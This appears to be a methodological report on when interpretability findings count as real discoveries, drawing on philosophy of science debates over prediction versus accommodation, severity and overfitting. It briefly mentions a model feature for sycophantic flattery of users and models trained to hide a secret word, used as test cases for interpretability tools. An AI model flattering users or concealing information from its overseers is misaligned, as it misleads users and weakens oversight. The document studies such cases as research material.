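# What should count as a genuine discovery by an interpretability method

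## What interpretability tools report, and how a result can be settled in advance

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. The network behind a chatbot performs a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its developers choose the layout, but an automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, without recording what they are for. Interpretability researchers build tools to work out what information the network holds at some stage of its computation and how it gets from a question to an answer.

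Interpretability teams often report results that look like discoveries, such as that a model has an internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or of a user's mood. Some of these reports hold up well. Others mostly reflect the data the researchers happened to choose, or a tool flexible enough to find something wherever they apply it. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory is better supported by predicting a fact than by fitting one its author already knew, and much of that argument applies to interpretability.

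### What the tools take in and return

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, the list probably has more than 10,000 numbers, according to David Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number, and the weighted sum is a score for how far the activation lies along that direction.

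Saliency maps are the simplest tool to read. Given one input and one output, a saliency map scores each word (or each pixel, if the input is a picture) by how much the output would shift if that word changed or disappeared. The scores apply only to that input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that they also depend on choices that are not properties of the network, such as which "blank" input is used for comparison.

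A probe is a small classifier trained on activations and labels that the researcher supplies. It learns a direction whose score predicts the label, and the researcher gets back that direction and an accuracy figure. The accuracy depends partly on the network, but Yonatan Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that it also depends on the type of probe and the dataset used to train it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that takes in an activation x, turns it into a longer list z, and tries to rebuild the original from z. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises a loss which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, write as

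L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. It forces z to keep the information in x. This term alone would be of little use, because z is longer than x and could simply copy it. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of the numbers in z and multiplies the sum by λ, a constant that the researcher picks. This penalizes activity, so most of z falls to zero for any given input. A larger λ produces more zeros and a rougher reconstruction. In the largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, z had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will represent one concept, though neither term of the loss measures whether it does.

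Each unit still needs a label for what it means, and with millions of units, another language model usually writes the labels. Researchers show this model texts on which a unit is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then score the label by checking how well it predicts the unit's activity on other texts.

Circuit analysis looks for the parts of the network that carry out one computation together. Chalmers describes a well-known method that starts from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". Researchers scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they restore the original activations one place at a time and note which restorations bring back "Paris". A full circuit analysis produces a diagram of components and connections. Peng and colleagues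 discuss the sum 36 + 59, for which researchers found one active unit for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Together, these units give 95.

The newest tools report their results in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. They used about a million training examples with known answers, such as whether the text behind an activation was positive in tone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does without most of the known answers. One model describes an activation, a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. After training,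 the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The descriptions also contained many false claims. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

### The angry user

The example used throughout is invented. A researcher collects 400 messages to a chatbot and labels 200 angry and 200 calm. The researcher runs them through the model, records the activation at layer 12 for the last token of each message (4,000 numbers per message), and trains a probe on these activations. The probe finds a direction that separates the two groups, and it correctly sorts 95 of 100 further messages. The researcher then reports that layer 12 represents "the user is angry".

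Real work can look much like this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each. To find the direction for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Unlike the invented researcher, they then ran a long series of checks.

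The data is the first thing that could have fixed the invented result before anyone looked inside the network. The 400 messages contain one contrast, angry against calm, so the probe can't be used to answer any other question. If the angry messages are also the ones about refunds or in capital letters, a direction for refunds or capitals will score just as well. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about honesty and formality. Where the two occur together in the examples, the data can't be used to distinguish an "honesty" direction from a "formality" direction. Chalmers adds that this kind of probe cannot find a proposition nobody thought to look for.

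Sofroniew and colleagues ran into this problem when their directions responded to some things unrelated to emotion. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, but grant that some contamination probably remains. In another check, they took a message about having just swallowed some Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores changed with the dose although the wording stayed almost the same, which is hard to attribute to the vocabulary of the stories. However, the method still produces only one direction for each of the 171 words it starts with.

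The tool can also settle a result in advance, by returning a finding for any network. With 400 points in 4,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly under almost any labelling, including one decided by coin toss. The 100 further messages only partly address this problem, because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews, to some degree, from a language model with random weights.

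Tools that answer in sentences have a version of this fault, because the describing model may already know the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested describers on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. One trained describer, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, answered 64 percent correctly from the activations. The same base model also scored 64 percent when given only the original text and the question, without activations. With a Mistral model, the text-only version scored higher, at 68 percent to 61. So a good score on those questions is no evidence that the describer has extracted anything from the network. Questions whose answers are absent from the text are a better test. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating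 it, so the prompt could not supply the answer. Their oracle named the word only 21 percent of the time, but the best earlier tool that looked inside the model did so 4 percent of the time.

The last step is naming the result. The probe returns 4,000 weights, and the researcher, who was looking for anger, labels them "the user is angry". The same weights might also fit the label "insults present" or "an apology is due". Chalmers gives an example from the Claude 3 Sonnet features, where a unit labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user. But a system can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the label could describe the model's behaviour rather than anything it represents.

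Some tools are more prone to these faults than others. An SAE largely avoids the one about data because nobody picks the contrasts in advance, and Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on this. It is still prone to the other two, because its loss has a minimum for any collection of activations from any network, and a language model asked what a set of texts has in common will nearly always name something.

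### Four claims one result might support

The claim "Layer 12 represents anger" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the distinctions between these meanings from neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problem decades earlier.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain the information, meaning that someone with access to them could tell angry messages from calm ones. Accuracy on new messages supports this claim, subject to the doubts above. Failure to find the information is only weak evidence that it is absent, because the tool may have missed it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives this caution about its own method, which turns activations back into text.

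A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, which could be present but unused. In human vision, Hu and colleagues note, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Some philosophers think use is part of what "represent" means. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern counts as a representation only if the system uses the information for its task. The usual evidence of use comes from intervening on the network. Researchers who had trained a network on the board game Othello changed its activations to encode a black tile as white, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. In the angry user example, the researcher would push activations along the direction and see whether the replies change.

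Suppose the chatbot apologises less when the researcher turns the direction down. A claim about what role the direction plays needs further evidence. The direction might carry an estimate of the user's mood to later layers, which then set the tone. Or it might trigger apologies, in which case it would also be active when a calm user reports a missing parcel. Turning it down would reduce apologies in either case, so to distinguish the two the researcher has to say in advance which other quantities should change and which should stay the same. This is difficult because when researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes partly compensate.

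The most ambitious claim is about the world outside the model. For example, if the direction scores high on coldly polite messages full of dates and order numbers, the researcher might conclude that angry customers turn formal. That may be true, but a model can learn patterns that do not hold among real customers. Hu and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses to check against independent data.

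Papers often mix up these grades. Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged the wording stronger than the method allowed in 53.5 percent of cases. That figure measures loose wording rather than false results, and it falls to 47 percent if one excuses habits of speech such as "the circuit" for "a circuit". Language models did most of the rating.

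### New to whom?

Calling something a discovery suggests that it is new, and "new" is also ambiguous. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had. The same distinction applies to facts. When Peng and colleagues speak of SAEs finding "unknown" concepts, they mean that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, though the concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

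Whether a fact is good evidence for a result depends on whether it was used to reach that result, not on either sort of newness. Philosophers call a fact "use-novel" if it was not used in this way. The probe's accuracy on its own 400 training messages is new to everyone, since no one had computed it before, but it is almost worthless as support because the researcher chose the direction to make that number high. By contrast, support staff have known for years that the chatbot apologises profusely when customers swear at it, and the researcher knows this too but did not use it in choosing the messages, the layer or the name. If the direction turns out to account for those apologies, that is some evidence for the result, even though the apologies were already known.

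So a test can produce surprising facts without reducing the original doubt. Which designs can rule out a result fixed by the data, which by the tool, and which by the name?

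## Theory: when a fact counts as new for a hypothesis

Philosophers took well over a century to arrive at use-novelty. The dispute began with theories about things nobody could see, such as particles of light or waves in a medium. An author could nearly always adjust such a theory until it fitted the known facts, so the fit proved little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, the nineteenth-century scientists John Herschel and William Whewell also wanted theories to successfully predict phenomena that nobody had yet observed. Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and so must be true.

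John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange to see scientific thinkers put any weight on them. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained why prediction might seem to matter when it doesn't. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, while people who propose one afterwards may have only its fit to the data. For Keynes the extra support comes from that other reason, so a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

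In everyday cases, known facts sometimes support a hypothesis made to fit them and sometimes don't. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, recalls that nineteen callers claimed responsibility for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing within a day of the explosion. Nobody gave them much credence, because they called after the first news reports. But within a week investigators had used an identification number on a piece of the wrecked van to find the man who rented it. They had a good case, even though they too started from known facts and looked for a hypothesis to fit them.

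### Lakatos and the trouble with Mercury

Karl Popper admired theories that observation could prove wrong. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends by a particular amount as it passes the sun, and observers could check this during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis, whose followers seemed able to explain any behaviour.

Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach in the 1970s by judging whole research programmes. Members of a programme keep a "hard core" of claims and change a "protective belt" of further assumptions when observations go against them. Each change produces a new theory with the same core. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected new fact, and empirically progressive if observations then confirm such predictions. A programme is degenerating if its members only modify it to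 accommodate facts that others have found. In the long run, the more empirically progressive programme replaces its rival.

*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses two attempts to rescue a theory from contrary evidence that show the difference. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newtonian astronomers had calculated. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and worked out what unknown planet would explain the discrepancy, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Creationists who hold that God made the world in 4004 BC face a similar difficulty with fossils. Some follow Philip Gosse in supposing that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. This also preserves their central claim, but it leaves nothing further to look for.

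Popper and Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Mercury's orbit shows why this rule is too strict. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, shifts slowly, and Newtonian physics gave the wrong figure for the shift. Astronomers had known the right figure for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity yielded it. Under the strict rule, this success does not count in the theory's favor, yet Worrall reports that serious commentators rate it at least as highly as the theory's predictions of unknown facts. The rule also lacks a rationale, because the theory and the measurements would have been the same if astronomers had measured the shift a year after Einstein's paper.

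In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is new for a theory if it was not part of the problem that the theory's author was trying to solve. Gardner pointed out in 1982 that Zahar's treatment of Mercury relied instead on Einstein not having used the planet's orbit to build general relativity. These two criteria can give different answers, since an author may hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory. Gardner also saw a case for asking only whether the author knew the fact, because people can tailor a theory to a known fact without noticing.

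In 1974, Alan Musgrave defined a fact as new for a theory if the best available rival does not already imply it. Mercury's orbit counts as new for Einstein's theory, because Newtonian physics got it wrong. But Worrall objects that the definition gives odd results in other cases. Newton's theory and Einstein's both account for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. By Musgrave's rule, Newton's theory would have lost this support on the day Einstein published, although nothing about the theory or the Earth had changed. The precession supports both theories but cannot be used to choose between them.

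In 1978 Worrall settled on use-novelty as the condition for support. Douglas and Magnus (2013) observe in *State of the field* that this change made novelty harder to check. It is fairly easy to find out whether a prediction came before the evidence, but harder to find out whether a scientist used evidence that already existed.

### Fixing a wavelength

The rule still looks too harsh, because scientists often, and rightly, use data to build theories. In his mature view, Worrall keeps the rule's main idea by asking which part of a theory the data support. His example is a nineteenth-century scientist who already accepts the core claim that light is a wave. That claim implies that the yellow light of a sodium lamp has some wavelength, but not which one, so the wavelength is a free parameter.

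To find it, the scientist shines the light through two narrow slits onto a screen. Waves from the two slits reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, which produces a row of bright and dark bands called fringes. The first bright fringe to either side of the central one lies where light from one slit has travelled exactly one wavelength further than light from the other. Let d be the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next. With λ now standing for the wavelength, and allowing for some idealisation, the wave theory implies

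X / √(X² + D²) = λ / d

and therefore

λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

The scientist can measure everything on the right. If the slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is one metre away, and the fringe appears 1.18 millimetres from the centre, the wavelength is about 590 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

Anyone who accepts the wave theory now has excellent reason to accept the version that sets the wavelength at 590 nanometres. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. But the measurement gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to accept the theory, because if the fringe had appeared at 1.5 millimetres, the scientist would have calculated 750 nanometres and kept the wave theory. Gosse's version of creationism gets the same kind of support. The fossils settle which version to believe for someone already committed to creation in 4004 BC, but they give everyone else no reason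 to believe any version.

The 590 figure is respectable because there was other evidence that light is a wave. That evidence lets the scientist believe the figure outright, rather than only on the condition that light is a wave.

Worrall describes two sources for this other evidence. One is a further test of the fitted theory. With the wavelength set at 590 nanometres, the theory predicts that when the same light passes through a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the first dark band on a screen one metre away will lie 5.9 millimetres from the centre. The scientist has no number left to adjust, so the theory could fail the test. If the band appears there, the result supports the wave theory itself as well as the version with 590 in it. This is unconditional confirmation. Similarly, Newtonians could use the data on Uranus only to work out which planets to believe in, while the sighting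 of Neptune supported Newton's theory in general.

The other source is a fact that follows from the core claim with only natural assumptions added. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it sometimes reverses direction for a while. Followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a small extra circle to Mars's path and choose its size and speed to match the reversals. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to go backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries, but on Worrall's account it still supports Copernicus unconditionally. This support depends on which assumptions count as natural. Worrall admits that one could invent an extra motion for Mars that exactly cancels the effect, and dismisses the idea as monstrous. That seems right for Mars, but it is a judgement that will be harder to make in a field with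 less settled theory.

The most famous case in the debate involves both old and new facts. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, implied that the shadow of a small opaque disc has a bright spot at its centre, and the spot did appear. Defenders of the rival theory, in which light consists of particles, suggested that forces at the disc's edge might push the particles to that point. Their core claim gave them no reason to propose such forces apart from the spot itself, so the spot supports the wave theory and not theirs. Fresnel had also made 125 measurements of the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge, which were a familiar kind of pattern. His theory matched 115 of them to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Worrall thinks these old facts count in the same way as the spot, and that the committee judging Fresnel's work for a prize gave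 them more weight than the spot.

Ronald Giere read the same episode and came to the opposite conclusion about the straight edge. He argued that Fresnel would not have considered any theory that got the familiar pattern wrong, so whatever theory he put forward was bound to get it right. Giere and Worrall disagree about what it means to have "used" a fact. On Worrall's account, no one set a parameter from the straight-edge fringes, but Fresnel may have rejected candidate theories because of them. A researcher who tries several tools and publishes the one that gave sensible answers has used the data in Giere's sense.

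Worrall thinks unconditional confirmation should count for more because it would be something like a miracle if an entirely wrong theory kept getting such facts right. He does not claim that this is much of a justification, and concludes only that a successful theory is probably "along the right lines".

### Does it matter what the theorist had in mind?

Critics often complain that use-novelty makes evidence depend on the theorist's biography. Jarrett Leplin wrote in 1997 that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem relevant to how well supported the theory is. Musgrave had made the point earlier with an example of two scientists who reach the same theory, one by using a certain fact and the other without using it. Under use-novelty, the fact supports the theory when the second scientist proposes it but not when the first does, which is absurd because the theory and the fact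 are the same in both cases.

Worrall replies that we can settle the question by examining a theory's core claim, without evidence of what the scientists intended. Nothing in the wave theory of light explains why sodium light has one wavelength rather than another, so anyone who wants the number must get it from data, whatever their intentions. In the essay on theory change, Worrall makes the same point about creationism. Its treatment of fossils is flawed because creationists had to know about the fossils in order to write them into the theory. The fact that people already knew about the fossils is not itself the problem.

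Musgrave's two scientists can then differ only in a few ways. One of them might guess 590 nanometres by luck. The guess does not show that the wave theory leads to that number, so the two-slit fringes still give the theory no support. Or the core claim might contain a reason for the number that only one scientist notices, in which case the fringes supported the core claim all along. Finally, one scientist might set the wavelength from the two-slit experiment and predict the single-slit result, while the other does the reverse. In both cases, one result fixes the wavelength and the other supports the theory. Worrall gives a theory a score of two if it implies both results without needing either to fix a parameter. The wave theory scores one, and a particle theory that has to build in both results scores zero.

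I think this answers Leplin well when the core claim is precise enough for people to agree on what it leaves open, as it is in the wave theory. If the core claim is vague, people can disagree about whether a fact followed from it or someone had to put it in, and the scientist's notebooks become relevant again.

### An urn and a class average

Giere and others held an even stricter view, the null support thesis, that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", even if the hypothesis was badly wrong.

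Colin Howson refuted the thesis with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, and does this 1,000 times. If 300 of the draws are black, standard statistics suggests that between 27 and 33 percent of the tickets are black. The draws are the only source of this hypothesis, and they are also very good evidence for it.

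Mayo gives an even simpler example. The average SAT score of the students in a logic class is the sum of their scores divided by the number of students. If the result is 1121, the hypothesis "the average is 1121" comes entirely from the data, and no further test could support it better.

Mayo thinks Giere's argument confuses two probabilities. A procedure that builds a hypothesis to fit the data will always produce one that fits, but it doesn't follow that it will often produce a *false* one. Mayo imagines a test that rings a bell whenever a hypothesis passes. The bell rings every time for a class average, an opinion poll with a 95 percent margin of error, and a pollster who reports majority support for the president whatever the sample shows. But the class average is never wrong, the opinion poll is wrong about one time in twenty, and the pollster is wrong whenever the president lacks a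 majority.

On this view, evidence for a hypothesis must come from a severe test. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives two conditions for severity. The data must fit the hypothesis, and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. If someone used the data to choose the hypothesis, that probability must account for how they chose it.

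Mayo came to this position after a car accident. Someone had dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, and a search near the scene found a car with a matching tail fin. Police had the driver back into the Camaro again, and the fin, which had silver paint chips on it, fitted the dent perfectly. The dent was used both to find the suspect and to convict him, but the wrong car would almost certainly not have fitted so well.

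Other searches are much less reliable. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, describes a researcher who checks twenty factors for correlation with an outcome and reports the one that reaches statistical significance. At the usual threshold, a single unrelated factor chosen in advance has a 5 percent chance of looking significant. If all twenty factors are unrelated to the outcome and independent of each other, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The reported correlation fits the data as well as the tail fin fitted the dent, but the search would probably have produced something like it even if there was nothing to find. Mayo (2025) counts such flexibility among the main worries in the current "statistical crisis of science".

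Severity also limits what a new prediction can establish. The 1919 eclipse is the standard example of a risky prediction, but the astronomers had to use the eclipse photographs to correct for differences in scale and alignment between plates. Einstein's theory implied a deflection of 1.75 seconds of arc at the sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation gave 0.87. The team at Sobral in Brazil obtained 1.98, with a standard error of 0.18. That is more than six standard errors above the Newtonian figure, so a deflection of only 0.87 was practically ruled out. But Einstein's theory covers much besides starlight, and it could have been wrong about the rest while the photographs came out the same. Mayo concludes that the observations severely tested one piece of the theory and left the rest untested.

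### Worrall against Mayo

Worrall accepts that the scores are conclusive evidence for the class average, but says that adding them up is a demonstration and that it is odd to call it a test. A test must have some possible outcome that contradicts the theory. Mayo's definition also depends on how likely the hypothesis was to pass if it were false, and once someone has added up the scores correctly, the average cannot be anything other than 1121.

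Howson's urn is different because the estimate could be wrong. Worrall points out that everyone assumes the proportion of black tickets stays fixed during the draws. The draws support the estimate given this assumption, but they were never meant to support the assumption itself. The urn is therefore a case of conditional confirmation in which nobody doubts the condition. In science people often do doubt the condition, and Worrall thinks Mayo's account goes wrong in those cases. For example, the version of the wave theory that sets the wavelength at 590 nanometres was certain to match the two-slit fringes whether or not light is a wave.

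I think Mayo can accept most of this. The two-slit experiment severely tests the claim that *if* sodium light is a wave, its wavelength is about 590 nanometres, but it does not test whether light is a wave. The two accounts agree about this and differ over whether measuring something counts as testing. Douglas and Magnus draw a distinction that helps explain why the argument lasted so long. They distinguish two steps, the first from raw data to a stable pattern in the world and the second from such patterns to a theory that explains them. The class average and the urn belong to the first step, and Worrall's wave theory belongs to the second. Data can safely be used twice to describe a pattern and still give no support to an explanation when reused.

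Worrall's account makes it easy to see which part of a theory a fact supports. Mayo's deals better with hunting, because we can use it to work out how much a search has weakened the evidence. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, who trace the danger of accommodation to overfitting, doubted that a severity requirement could rule out hunting without also ruling out honest measurement. Mayo replies that they calculated severity without taking into account how the hypothesis was chosen.

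### The angry-user probe

Worrall's examples come from optics and astronomy, and Mayo's mostly from statistics. Neither wrote about the probe from the previous section, so applying their accounts to it is this report's inference.

The core claim, "the model represents anger as a direction", does not imply which direction, at which layer, or how high a score must be before a message counts as angry. The researcher used the 400 labelled messages to set these free parameters, so accuracy on those messages plays the same role as the two-slit fringes. The messages are some evidence about which direction represents anger, assuming one does, but they are no evidence for that assumption.

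The fringes and the wave theory together determine the sodium lamp's wavelength to within measurement error. The probe's direction is less constrained because there are many more dimensions than messages. Countless directions fit equally well, and the training procedure picks one of them. So even a researcher who is sure of the core claim should not be sure of this direction.

The 95 correct answers on 100 further messages are better evidence, because the researcher did not use those messages to set anything. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a billion billion attempts. So some direction at layer 12 does separate messages of this kind, and Mayo would call that claim severely tested. The claim about anger is not severely tested if the angry messages were also the ones about refunds. The result would then fit both explanations, as the precession of the equinoxes fits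 both Newton's theory and Einstein's, and could not be used to choose between them.

How the researcher chose layer 12 also matters. Suppose the model has 32 layers, and the researcher trained a probe at every one, scored them all on the 100 further messages, and reported the best. Those messages then helped set a parameter. A worthless probe gets 60 or more out of 100 about 3 percent of the time, but the best of 32 worthless probes does so about 60 percent of the time, if their results are independent. A reported score of 60 would therefore be very weak evidence that the probe works. A score of 95 would still be extremely unlikely by chance, so the search would do little to weaken that result. In cases like this, Mayo's approach is more useful than a flat ban on using data twice.

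For evidence about anger itself, the researcher needs a test like the single slit. The researcher keeps the direction, layer and threshold fixed and works out what else should be true if the direction stands for anger. Calm requests for refunds should score low, and furious messages about something else should score high. If refunds explain the original result, the scores should be reversed. The Tylenol check by Sofroniew and colleagues had this form. The facts need not be recent discoveries. The chatbot's familiar apologies to customers who swear can serve as evidence here, as Mercury's already known orbit did for general relativity.

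Some of these checks will fail, and the researcher may then revise the claim. If furious messages in French score low, the researcher can say that the model has a separate direction for anger in French. If sarcastic messages score low, perhaps sarcasm belongs to a later layer. Each change protects the core claim, and each might be correct, as the proposal of an unknown planet was. Lakatos would judge the revised claim by whether it leads to something the researcher did not already have. A French direction fitted to the French messages that scored low explains those messages and nothing else. If the same direction, left unchanged, also picks out angry messages in a set of French reviews that nobody had looked at, the result is closer to the discovery of Neptune.

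## Theory: accommodation as a risk of overfitting

A direction fitted to 400 messages will partly reflect accidents of that sample. Perhaps three of the angry customers happened to mention a kettle. With thousands of adjustable weights, the probe can use kettles to sort those three correctly, but it will then score calm messages about kettles too high. Statisticians call it overfitting when a model fits the noise in a sample along with the pattern, which makes its later predictions worse.

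Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodating data is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Their main question is narrower than Worrall's, which was whether data support a core claim such as "light is a wave". They mostly ask how accurately a theory will predict more data of the same kind. To answer that, one can sometimes count Worrall's free parameters and calculate how much to penalize a theory for them.

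Their working example is curve fitting. Suppose a scientist measures two quantities, X and Y, ten times, and Y rises in a straight line with X, apart from measurement error. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and even the best-fitting line will miss most of the points slightly. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it has to swing up and down to fit the errors, so its prediction for an eleventh measurement will often be far off.

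### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists and one data set, D. Penny Predictor proposes a theory when she has only part of the data, D1, and then predicts the rest, D2, very accurately. Annie Accommodator has all of D from the start and fits her theory to it. Which theory we should expect to do better on further data depends on what else we know. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, sets out the five cases that Hitchcock and Sober consider.

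If Penny and Annie have proposed the same theory, we have no reason to favor one over the other, because the theory makes the same predictions whoever proposed it. This is true even if we don't know what the theory is. Musgrave's two scientists, who reached the same theory by different routes, are an example.

Now suppose the theories differ and we can inspect both. We can then ask how well each one fits and how much freedom its author had in making it fit. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to combine the two in one number, now known as the Akaike score:

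score of M = log Pr(D | L(M)) − k

M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and L(M) is the member that fits best, meaning the one that makes the data most probable. The first term, the log-likelihood, is the natural logarithm of the probability that L(M) gives the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Under conditions discussed below, the score is an unbiased estimate of how well L(M) will predict new data, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average.

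The subtraction corrects for using the same data to choose the curve and to evaluate it. Each adjustable parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average by fitting the noise in the sample. On new data, where the noise is different, it lowers the log-likelihood by about the same amount, so the difference is about one unit per parameter.

Suppose the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −20 with 2 parameters, and the best curve from a more flexible family has −16 with 8. The flexible curve fits better, since it makes the data e⁴, or about 55, times more probable. But the scores are −20 − 2 = −22 for the line and −16 − 8 = −24 for the curve, so we should expect the line to predict better. Six extra parameters would raise the log-likelihood by about three on average even if there was nothing but noise for them to follow, and by four or more about a quarter of the time.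 To earn their place, they had to raise it by more than six. (Statisticians often multiply the score by −2, which gives 44 and 48 here, and the lower number wins.)

If Annie proposed the line and Penny proposed the curve, we should favor Annie's line. Penny's successful prediction gives us no further reason to trust her curve, because it was a rough guide to something we can now estimate directly.

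The history matters when we cannot see the theories. Suppose we know only that Annie's curve passes exactly through every point in D, while Penny's passed exactly through every point in D1 and then came close to D2. Both have probably overfitted, but Penny cannot have fitted the noise in D2, because she did not have D2, so we should trust her curve more. If instead we do not know how either chose a curve, Penny's success is some evidence that she balanced fit and simplicity sensibly. Annie may have done so too, but we have no evidence either way.

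In the last case we know that both were careful. Each chose the curve with the best Akaike score, Penny using D1 and Annie using all of D. Annie does better because she took the same precaution and had more data. If D is four times the size of D1, for example, the typical error in her estimate of a slope will be about half of Penny's. Hitchcock and Sober consider Annie's approach the best option, so although they defend prediction, they recommend accommodation for anyone who can do it safely.

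They take no stand on how often each case arises in science. They suggest that the idea extends beyond curves. Ptolemy and Copernicus each started by putting one body at the centre, and one can treat the further details of each system as adjustable parameters, though how to count them is much less clear than it is for curves.

### When counting parameters fails

Akaike's result is an approximation for large samples. It needs many more observations than parameters, and the observations should be independent and come from the same source as the data we want to predict. One setting of the parameters should fit the data best, and the fit should get steadily worse as we move away from it. The family should also contain a curve fairly close to the truth.

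The angry-user probe violates several of these conditions. It has one weight for each of the 4,000 numbers in an activation, plus a threshold, so k is 4,001, and there are only 400 messages. Suppose the probe gives a probability that each message is angry. A flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly, so the researcher can always improve the fit by scaling up the weights and threshold together, which moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The log-likelihood approaches zero without reaching it, so no setting of the weights and threshold is best.

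If we use the limit anyway, the probe's score is 0 − 4,001 = −4,001. A baseline that ignores the activations and gives every message a 50 percent chance of being angry has no adjustable parameters, so its score is its log-likelihood, 400 × log 0.5, or about −277. According to these scores, the baseline should predict new messages far better than the probe, yet the probe correctly sorted 95 of 100 further messages. The probe would also have scored −4,001 if the labels had been assigned at random, so the score doesn't depend on whether the activations carry any information about anger.

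Part of the problem is that the probe has much less freedom in practice than k implies. Common training procedures favour small weights or stop early, so they can't reach most of the possible settings. The remaining freedom is hard to calculate.

A simpler probe would make the score usable again. The researcher could reduce each activation to ten summary numbers, chosen without looking at the labels, and fit 11 parameters to the 400 messages. If the log-likelihood were −60, the score would be −71, well above −277. But this only works if the researcher chose the ten numbers without using the labels. Malcolm Forster and Sober, who applied Akaike's result to these debates in 1994, noted that someone could misuse the score by finding the best-fitting curve first and then presenting it as a family of one, with no adjustable parameters. In this example, that would improve the score from −71 to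 −60 without changing any predictions. They argued that Akaike's framework, properly understood, rules this out. But a reader who sees only the finished probe still has to trust the researcher's account of how it was chosen, so we sometimes need to know the history to get k right.

Douglas and Magnus, as Syrjänen reports, argue that scientists are often unsure whether Akaike's assumptions hold, and that predicting data nobody has yet collected gives further assurance against overfitting.

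### Coin tosses and archers

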